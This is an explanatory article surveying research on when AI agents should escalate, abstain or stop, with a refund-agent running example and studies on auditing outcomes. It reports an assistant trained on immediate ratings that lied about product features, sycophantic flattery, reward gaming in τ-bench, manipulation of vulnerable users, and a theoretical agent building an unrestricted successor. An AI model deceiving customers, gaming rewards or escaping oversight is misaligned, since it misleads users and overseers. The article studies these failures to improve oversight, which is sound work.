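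On 400 ALFWorld tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68.3% of the time on its own. When GPT-5.2 took over the uncertain steps, success rose to 80.8%, about as good as the 78.3% that GPT-5.2 achieved by itself. Handing over about 15% of decisions was reportedly enough. But when GPT-5.2 took over a similar number of randomly chosen steps, success reached 77.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a better model make some of the decisions. Choosing those decisions by uncertainty added 3.8 points, which isn't much larger than the margin of error.

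The threshold was also the same at every step, whether the agent was looking around a room or about to pick up the wrong object. A rule that considered how serious each mistake would be might achieve more with the same budget, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Where language models draw the line

Most agents have no explicit cutoff for asking for help, but researchers can infer one from the agents' behavior. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on five sets of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom people would save in a self-driving car dilemma.

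Each case included a sentence stating a simple rule's accuracy on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person. Across the first four sets, the team plotted how often each model escalated at each stated accuracy and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which this line crosses 50% escalation.

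| Model family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini 53%, GPT-5-nano 91% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B 56%, Qwen3.5-397B 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B 85%, Mixtral 8x7B above 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick 92%, Llama 3.3 70B above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. The thresholds are rough summaries because several models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. Neither model size nor model family predicted the thresholds.

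This part of the test gave the models no information about costs, so no threshold was right or wrong. In the refund example, though, the differences would be expensive. On claims where the agent is right 80% of the time, a model with a threshold of 56% would usually act, at an average loss of $40, instead of paying $10 for a perfect review. On claims where the agent is right 99% of the time, a model with a threshold above 100% would usually pay $10 for a review to avoid an expected loss of $2.

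The team then removed the sentence about accuracy and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This self-estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its self-estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

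To see whether instructions could move the thresholds, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the best cutoff at 75%. They counted how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
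| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only when it was given the costs and allowed to reason about them. Fine-tuning was more effective. The team trained the model on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the sentence, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. After this training, it made nearly perfect choices, including on the film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training.

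This success depended on the sentence stating how likely the model was to be right. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At a cost ratio of four, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught it to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own accuracy, and a refund agent rarely gets such a sentence.

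### When one mistake is permanent

To apply the cost rule, an agent needs a probability that it is right, which it may not have in a new situation. Agents usually get one by trying things and seeing what happens. Theorists measure how well this works by regret, which is how much worse an agent does than a chosen standard. Many learning algorithms guarantee that average regret per step falls towards zero, but they do so by trying essentially every kind of behaviour.

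Learning by trial and error fails if one mistake is permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that someone resets the agent or that it can recover from any error. Some instead compare the agent only with what was still possible after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent stuck in Hell performs optimally, because no action there is better than any other.

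An agent with a mentor can find out which action is safe by asking, without trying any. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set the demanding goal that such an agent's total risk of catastrophe, not just its average risk per step, should approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows. The total matters because small risks add up over many steps.

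The same paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof uses a case where the possible situations fall into many sections, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no clue about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each wrong choice has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one altogether.

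To escape this result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. They also assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any other situation s′,

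$$|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))| \le \kappa\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

where κ is a constant and the right-hand side grows with the distance between the two situations. In words, the mentor's advice for one case is nearly as safe in a very similar case. The 2025 paper gives the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which probably carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable description of the X-rays would have to place the two spots far apart. The shop's refund window has exactly this kind of jump, since a claim on day 30 is valid and one on day 31 isn't. A measure of similarity that only counted days would mislead the agent.

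The agent predicts what the mentor would do using a weighted vote of candidate policies, and it updates the vote when it asks. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the most similar past case in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If that case is more than ε away from the current one, it asks. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving its predictions. Asking about unfamiliar cases limits the risk added by each wrong prediction to κε, so the total added risk is at most κε times the number of wrong predictions, which learning keeps low.

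The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in a world where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. Over T steps, both total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The exponent is below 1, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks ever less often.

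The asking rate can take a very long time to fall, however. Ignoring constants, the formula gives a rate after a million steps of about 3% with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. The agent has to collect examples close to every situation it might meet, and each added feature multiplies the number it needs. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of existing examples could help a lot. They also assume that the agent measures similarity perfectly, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

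This agent never observes its reward and learns only from the mentor. That would protect the refund agent from the five-star ratings for refunds outside the rules, provided that the staff who answer its questions follow the rules. The guarantee requires a mentor that is almost always safe, though not necessarily optimal. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to build an application for which no such mentor exists.

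### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes a different approach, in which the agent pursues its reward but becomes cautious about losing it. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose.

The agent values a plan by its expected future reward, counting earlier rewards more heavily and scaling the total so that a perfect future is worth 1 and permanent disaster is worth −L. At each step:

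1. The agent works out the value of its best plan.
2. If that value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action, and the agent then checks again.
3. At random moments, whatever the value, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried.
4. The rest of the time, the agent follows its best plan.

Suppose L = 999 and the agent sees a probability x of permanent disaster in an otherwise perfect future. The plan's expected value is (1 − x) − 999x, or 1 − 1000x. This reaches −1 at x = 0.002, so a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough for the agent to hand control to the mentor.

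New events raise that probability because the agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, including some that match everything it has seen until a particular event happens, then give a reward of −L forever. If the event has never happened, no past observation is evidence against these environments. The agent gives more weight to shorter programs, so it gives such an environment more weight when the event is simpler to describe.

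Under the first theorem, which concerns capability, the agent expects to do at least about as well as its best mentor at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The probability that a random takeover begins falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million, but takeovers also become longer, so the mentors' share of the work falls slowly. If the agent discounts rewards by 10% per step, each takeover lasts about 23 steps by the millionth step, and mentors still act nearly a fifth of the time.

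The second theorem concerns safety. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises a given event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own planning never causes the event before a mentor has caused it. This covers bad events that nobody thought to list, as long as they are simple enough to describe.

The two theorems conflict over how large L should be. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L above 10^30, even if C is zero. But the paper's upper limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, and part of its bound on lost performance grows with L². Neither bound is useful at values that large. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether a practical balance exists.

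Nobody can run those experiments on the agent itself, because no computer can average over every possible program. A working version would have to approximate that average, and the theorems don't cover approximations. The theorems also don't guarantee that the mentors are safe. Once a mentor has caused a bad event, the agent's protection against repeating it weakens each time it happens. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it can't reach a level of performance that counts as a new event unless a mentor reaches it first. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop that successor.

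A refund agent of this kind would probably pass its first refund requests for software subscriptions to staff, but keep paying familiar parcel refunds that the rules don't allow.

### A helper the agent has never met

These theoretical agents can consult their mentors while they learn, but many real agents learn alone and get access to a helper only after release. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench (for "yielding and requesting control") to study this case. An agent first masters a set of training tasks by itself. It then faces different tasks alongside an expert that is good at them, and a rule determines which of the two acts at each step. The rule's designer can use only the agent, the training tasks and a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks.

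The team compared 23 methods in 19 environments, which included grid puzzles, video games and robot-arm tasks. The score subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes and combines results over penalties from zero to the expert's average reward per step. At the highest penalty, an agent that hands the whole task to the expert scores about zero.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Random asking therefore competed well with asking based on uncertainty, as it did when GPT-5.2 took over steps in ALFWorld. In 10 environments, rules based on the agent's action probabilities or raw action scores did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

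To find out what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part at a time with a version that could use the test tasks and the expert. Choosing the best possible threshold helped little in most environments, but replacing the threshold rules with a neural network trained directly on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19. The agents could therefore have made better decisions about when to ask, but not by applying a single cutoff to a single score.

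In 15 environments, the trained network did better when it received the raw observations than when it had only the agent's internal state or action probabilities. The team takes this as a sign that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop a readable signal of when it needs help. That is consistent with what was seen in the CoinRun agent, whose internal state seemed to leave out the coin.

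The experts in YRC-Bench are programs that always cost the same to consult. At the shop, reviewers get busier when many customers write in at once, so a review can cost more. If the cost rises from $10 to $30 during a holiday rush, the cutoff with a perfect reviewer falls from 95% to 85%, and the agent should settle some claims itself that it would have handed over the week before.

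## When should an agent stop instead of asking?

Asking for help is useful only if someone can answer in time and knows more than the agent. When the courier has lost its records, a reviewer is barely more accurate than the refund agent, so asking loses $86 on average, compared with $80 for acting. The agent could also abstain and tell the customer that the claim will stay open until the courier restores its records. Abstaining is the best choice if the delay costs the shop $30 in goodwill, but if it costs $100 because the customer will probably shop elsewhere from now on, the agent should decide the claim itself.

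### What makes a fallback safe

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the slow answers added to the congestion. AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopping in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

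A whole fleet stopping in traffic is dangerous, even though one car stopping at the kerb does little harm. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then announced an update to make them cross dark intersections "more decisively". Parking gave the cars a better fallback, and the update should make them need it less often.

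A fallback is safe if its result stays acceptable for as long as it might have to last, in every situation where the agent might use it. It also has to work when the network is down and when many other agents are using it.

Doing nothing often fails this test. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database. It has deleted half of the old records but hasn't yet connected the website to the new ones. If it halts, the website can't find half of the customers' records. A safe fallback would restore the old database, which the agent can do only if it kept a copy. Or suppose a hospital's triage agent can't tell how ill a patient is. If it declines to rank the patient, the patient waits and may get worse. Treating every unclear case as urgent would be safer, unless there are so many that they delay the patients who really are urgent.

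In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose stopping partway through a task when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of the fallback. They tested this rule on language models solving mathematics problems, where a right answer was worth 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping a fixed amount in between. A small network read the model's hidden states and estimated its chance of finishing with the right answer. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the rule stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for simpler rules that stopped it equally often.

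The rule can stop an agent too early. Suppose stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing to the end is worth 0.4 on average. The next step is a harmless lookup that is equally likely to raise the value of continuing to 0.8 or cut it to 0. An agent that does the lookup can continue if the value rises and stop if it falls, which yields 0.65 on average, compared with 0.5 for stopping immediately.

An agent can also stop too late, because the value of stopping may fall as it acts. Although a half-written answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody, a half-finished task can be worse than either finishing it or never starting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to cancel a flight and book another, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the traveller with no flight. The agents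 should have checked that they could make the new booking before cancelling the old one.

An agent that stops should also tell people what went wrong. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes pausing the agent by blocking its next tool call, stating what is missing and keeping a record. The agent then asks the user, hands the task over, or makes one limited check. If nobody is available and the payment system returns an unclear response, the refund agent can look up the payment's status once instead of paying again, and leave the claim alone if the status is still unclear. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. The agents remained usable in 75% to 92% of the scenarios where they had permission to act, so the pauses also held up some legitimate work.

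### Telling an agent when to quit

The simplest way to get a language model to stop is to tell it when it should. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Each request was well-meant but left out something important. In one task, the user asked the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

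Each model did every task under its standard instructions and again with each of two additions. The short addition told the agent only that it could quit at any time. The long one required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. It also told the agent not to quit while it could still take a safe action or safely find out more. A researcher who hadn't seen the tasks wrote the long version. A judge scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

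The short addition raised safety by 0.17 on average and the long one by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. With the short addition, an agent could notice that the note had two addresses and still send the money to the first. The effect of the long addition varied widely between models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
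| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The small average loss of helpfulness is a little misleading because the six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, while the six open-weight models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.04.

Plaut, who supervised the project, cautions that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of quitting from that of general caution. An instruction to be careful, with no mention of quitting, might have worked as well. GPT-5's scores suggest that the distinction matters. Its average safety score rose by 0.33, but it quit only 17 of the 144 tasks. Raising all 17 from the worst score to the best would have increased the average by 0.35. Either GPT-5 would have handled almost all of those tasks as badly as possible, or the instruction also made it safer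 on tasks it finished.

Sometimes the agent quit by asking the user a question. In the Bitcoin task, the agent with the long instruction stopped and asked which address to use, which wouldn't help if nobody was there to reply. Every task had a gap in it, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, which made it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent passed a pair only if it acted in the first and either refused or asked for clarification in the second, so an agent that always quit would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, and correctly refused or asked for clarification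 in 59.1% of the others.

The models were no better at holding back when a task would change something than when it only called for a report. Three of them tried to send a $5 million bank transfer they should have declined, and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. When the reason to stop appeared partway through a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the warning from a tool, so a better detector wouldn't have helped much in those cases. In another 17.8% of all runs where they should have held back, the models took no harmful action but never clearly refused, so the user might not have known the task was unfinished.

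Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that training and testing push agents to carry on. They cite tests for web agents that give an agent zero whether it abstains or leaks a user's credit card details.

### Learning where it is safe to act

An agent could also learn from experience which cases it can handle, but only by acting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has a trained policy and no mentor. In each round it meets a situation x, described by n numbers, and either commits to its policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. This is called a bandit problem because the agent observes the reward for committing only if it commits.

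Liaw and Plaut assume that one situation, which they place at the origin, is completely familiar and that committing pays off there. The distance from the origin, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and the agent can calculate it. Situations arrive independently from a distribution that doesn't change. Finally, the reward r for committing can't change suddenly:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

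for some constant L. So if committing is worth 0.5 in one situation and L is 1, it is worth at least 0.3 in any situation within a distance of 0.2.

The first of two impossibility results concerns agents that explore without caution, as many bandit algorithms do when they start by trying every action once. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

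The second result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 rounds, every situation is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent has no reason to think either is more likely. It may lose 999 if it commits once to find out, or miss out on 1,000 in total if it never commits. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds whatever it does.

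The agent can do better when some situations are familiar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a ball of radius ln T around the origin, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the ball into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there loses reward, then abstains in that cell for good. If T is a million and L is 1, the radius is about 13.8, so the expected loss from any one commitment is not much more than 13.8.

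The ball doesn't grow as the agent gains experience. Longer runs get a bigger ball because they leave more time to make up for a bad mistake. The radius is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 7.6 for 2,000. If the agent doesn't know how long it will run, it can restart the algorithm in blocks that double in length, which widens the ball slowly.

Leaving out logarithmic factors and the reward missed outside the ball, total regret grows as

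$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}$$

Average regret per round then shrinks as $T^{-1/(n+2)}$, so halving it takes $2^{n+2}$ times as many rounds. That is 8 times as many if one number describes each situation, 4,096 times with ten numbers and about 5 × 10³⁰ times with a hundred. With the logarithmic factors included, even one number and a million rounds give a bound of about 1.9 per round if its constants equal 1, while an agent that always abstained could never lose more than 1 per round. The theorem shows that safe learning without a mentor is possible under these assumptions, but the rate it gives isn't practical for an agent that reads whole conversations.

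Other theoretical work suggests that getting no feedback after abstaining needn't be a serious handicap. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, consider an agent that classifies a stream of ordinary cases into which an adversary has mixed any number of planted ones. Abstaining counts as an error on ordinary cases but not on planted ones. Over a million cases, and ignoring constant factors, an agent choosing among the simplest kinds of rule can limit itself to about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions. It could instead make only about 32 mistakes, but with about 32,000 needless abstentions. If the adversary plans everything in advance, these trade-offs are essentially the best possible, and they stay the same up to a constant factor when the agent learns the right answer only if it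 doesn't abstain.

Both results assume unbiased feedback. Any answer Blanchard's agent sees is the true one, and Liaw and Plaut's agent sees the true reward plus random noise that averages zero. If the refund agent used star ratings as its reward, the cells containing refunds outside the rules would look profitable, and it would keep committing there.

### Stopping when the world responds differently

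An agent can also learn without any reward by imitating an expert. This is risky because its actions may have different effects after deployment, as steering does on ice. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies when such an agent should stop. The agent has recordings of an expert's situations and actions in the training environment. For the new environment, it has recordings of the situations the expert encountered but not the expert's actions.

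Many policies can match every recorded action in training and still differ in other situations. The agent follows one of them and uses a few others as validators. When the policies are deterministic, it stops as soon as any validator would act differently. For example, several policies might match every staff decision about parcels, but one would refund the full price of a half-used software subscription and another only half. The refund agent would then stop before paying.

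The method uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that disagree where it matters. Goel and colleagues prove that a random choice of at most 20 validators can keep the expected share of recorded runs where the agent stops too late to 5%. With n recordings from each environment and a finite set Π of candidate policies, two quantities shrink roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

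One measure is the rate at which the agent stops in the familiar environment. The other is its extra cost compared with the expert in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible cost. Neither depends directly on how many steps a task takes.

This guarantee covers only harm that occurs before the agent stops. It would hold equally for a car that pulls over and one that stops in the middle of an intersection, so the agent still needs a safe fallback. The guarantee also doesn't generally limit how often the agent stops in the new environment. After a large change, it might stop on nearly every run.

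The experiments measured deferral, because the expert took over once the agent stopped. With a pendulum 40% heavier than in training, the method closed 99.8% of the gap between never stopping and using the expert throughout, and it stopped in only 2.4% of familiar runs. With a simulated walking robot whose motors had dropped to 40% of their strength, it closed 51% of the gap. Simpler rules, such as stopping when enough policies disagreed, did about as well in four of the five environments.

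The method did badly when the change left few signs. After a single shove at the start of a run, the walking robot's later situations looked normal, and the method didn't help. In one version of Space Invaders, the expert took over so late that the result was worse than if the agent had never stopped.

### What the agent doesn't learn

Suppose the refund agent would decide 60 of its 100 software subscription claims correctly. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids 40 errors but gives up 60 good decisions. It also gets no ratings for subscription refunds and no record of whether paying them would have stopped customers from writing in again. So next month it will be just as unsure and abstain on the same kinds of claim, even if its reward was right about most of them.

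The agent keeps confidently paying parcel refunds that break the shop's rules. Developers could reward it for abstaining in the right cases, but they would first have to know which cases those are. They can't tell that the reward is wrong from the ratings the agent collects or the claims it declines, unless someone compares the claims with the shop's rules.

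## What do human checks of outcomes reveal, and how should they be sampled?

Customers rate the refund agent before they know whether its promises were true, so the agent can raise its ratings by what it writes. Pleasant wording can't change whether the money arrives or whether the refund follows the rules, and it affects whether the customer writes in again less than it affects the rating. Checking these outcomes a week later therefore gives better evidence than immediate approval, which had looked good for the GPT-4o update that flattered users.

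### A shopping assistant that pleased its customers

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far approval and outcomes can diverge. In its simulated shop, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either picks one of three options or buys nothing. Only the assistant has a table of every option's features, so the customer has to ask. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and rated the assistant.

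The team scored each purchase separately from the rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.67.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 2 7B, on ratings that customers gave right after deciding. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average rating reached 0.97 while the average true value of the purchases fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. In one example, the assistant said two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

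To fix this, the team delayed the rating. After the customer chose, a language model simulated what happened next, for example that the television turned out not to have 8K resolution, and then the customer rated the assistant. Training on these ratings gave an average rating of 0.41 and a true value of +0.18. When the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the true value was still +0.12.

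Simulated outcomes can work even when the simulator makes mistakes, because its predictions don't depend on the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant can't improve the simulated television by exaggerating. But the outcomes here were simple, since a product either had the feature or lacked it. If a simulator wrongly predicted which refunds would satisfy customers, the refund agent would learn those mistakes, so simulation can't replace checking real cases.

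Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes. Everyone rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it, and participants rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
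|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who saw only the immediate ratings would have judged the two assistants equally good. Only the second assistant's ratings correlated significantly with the true value of the decision. So the training seems to have made the advice worse and the ratings less reliable as evidence. Participants chose from fixed questions and read prepared answers, so the gap could be larger or smaller in free conversation.

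### Late, ambiguous and open to gaming

Outcomes take time, and the agent keeps deciding claims while the shop waits. Liang and colleagues give a bound on what an early check can miss. Suppose the benefits to a customer arrive in steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. A comparison of two policies that stops after N steps is then wrong by at most

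$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and one step per day, the total discounted value of all future outcomes is at most 10. A check after a week can be off by up to 4.3, and a check after 30 days by up to 0.4. The shop's seven-day limit is a compromise between speed and accuracy.

A bad outcome doesn't show what caused it. A customer may have written in again because the agent or the courier made a mistake, or because nobody had told the agent about a new rule. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta handles this for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Reviewers separate failures where the agent had the information it needed from failures where the business never supplied it. Retraining can fix only the first kind. Auditors also have to read the whole conversation, because some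 failures don't show up in any single message. For example, an agent may ask twice for the same order number or contradict a promise it made earlier.

Some bad decisions don't show up in the outcome data. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer may give up, and the shop then records no repeat contact. So the audit also has to compare each decision with the refund rules.

Outcome measures become less trustworthy once developers use them as training rewards. If the shop trained its agent to reduce repeat contact within seven days, the agent could learn to tell customers to wait ten days before writing again. Li (2026) notes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that degenerate agents can game the rewards in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, even though those rewards come from the final state of a database rather than anyone's opinion. Developers who train an agent on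 audit results need a separate check that is kept out of training.

### Why the sample has to be random

Staff who audit only the claims that look suspicious can miss most of the errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a novelty detector flagged claims that contained 40 errors and passed 900 parcel claims that contained another 60. If staff audit only the flagged claims, they can fix all 40 errors and see the error rate in their audits drop to zero while the other 60 continue. A random sample of 50 parcel claims would have about a 97% chance of including at least one error.

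Complaints cannot replace a random sample. Luo and Gao point out that explicit user feedback can be sparse and come mostly from a small group. In the shop, customers who receive refunds outside the rules have no reason to complain.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, analyses the same blind spot for changes to an agent. Its running example is a support agent much like the shop's. A judge estimates whether replies resolve customers' problems within policy, and the outcome that matters is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without a handoff. The team releases a change immediately if the judge's score rises by more than 2.9 percentage points and drops the change if the score falls by more than 3.0. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares real outcomes.

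Under this rule, the team stops measuring outcomes for the changes it trusts most. Schultzberg proves that the A/B tests on the middle group are compatible with any share of harmful changes among the immediate releases, from none to all. No analysis of the existing data can narrow this range, because the data contains no outcomes for those releases. The team can get this evidence by A/B testing a random fraction of the immediate releases. These tests run alongside the release, so they needn't delay it.

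A simulation shows the harm of leaving out random tests of immediate releases. From the seventh round of releases, large improvements in judged quality made real outcomes worse, as would be expected from over-optimising the judge's score. The share of releases that were harmful rose to 31%, although the rule was supposed to keep it to at most 10%. A monitor using only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the team also tested a random 40% of its immediate releases, the same type of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds, and harmful releases fell from 59 per run to 23. An audit rate of 40% is high, and detection would take longer at a lower rate.

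### How many cases to check

If a share p of all refund decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all right is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the shop checks 300 and finds no errors. The highest error rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. With n clean checks, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so 200 would give 1.5%.

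To find a rare failure, the shop has to solve the same equation for n. If one decision in 1,000 sends money to the wrong account, the chance of seeing at least one such case is $1 - 0.999^n$. This reaches 95% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

If an agent fails once in a thousand tasks, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of catching a failure, so finding none is weak evidence that such failures don't occur. Whether this matters depends on how much harm the failure does. A shop can tolerate a few wrong vouchers, but not an agent that occasionally publishes customers' bank details.

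If an audit finds 20 errors in 300 checks, the estimated error rate is 6.7%, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks. Stoianov and colleagues reported a critical-error rate of 0.7%, or about five errors in 722 stretches of conversation. If those stretches were a random sample, the true rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, well under the team's limit of 5%.

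An overall rate can hide a small group that the agent treats badly. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to manipulate vulnerable users who made up 2% of all users. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six of these users. Even if all six looked fine, the failure rate within the group could be as high as 39%. To address this, auditors can draw a separate random sample from each group that matters, but this works only for groups they have thought of.

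### Combining a judge with a few human checks

A judge can grade every refund cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Staff make fewer mistakes but can check only a sample. An established statistical method combines the two, and Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, recommend it as the default whenever money for human checks is available. The judge predicts the result for every case, and the audited cases then correct the predictions:

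$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\,(Y_i - m_i)\right]$$

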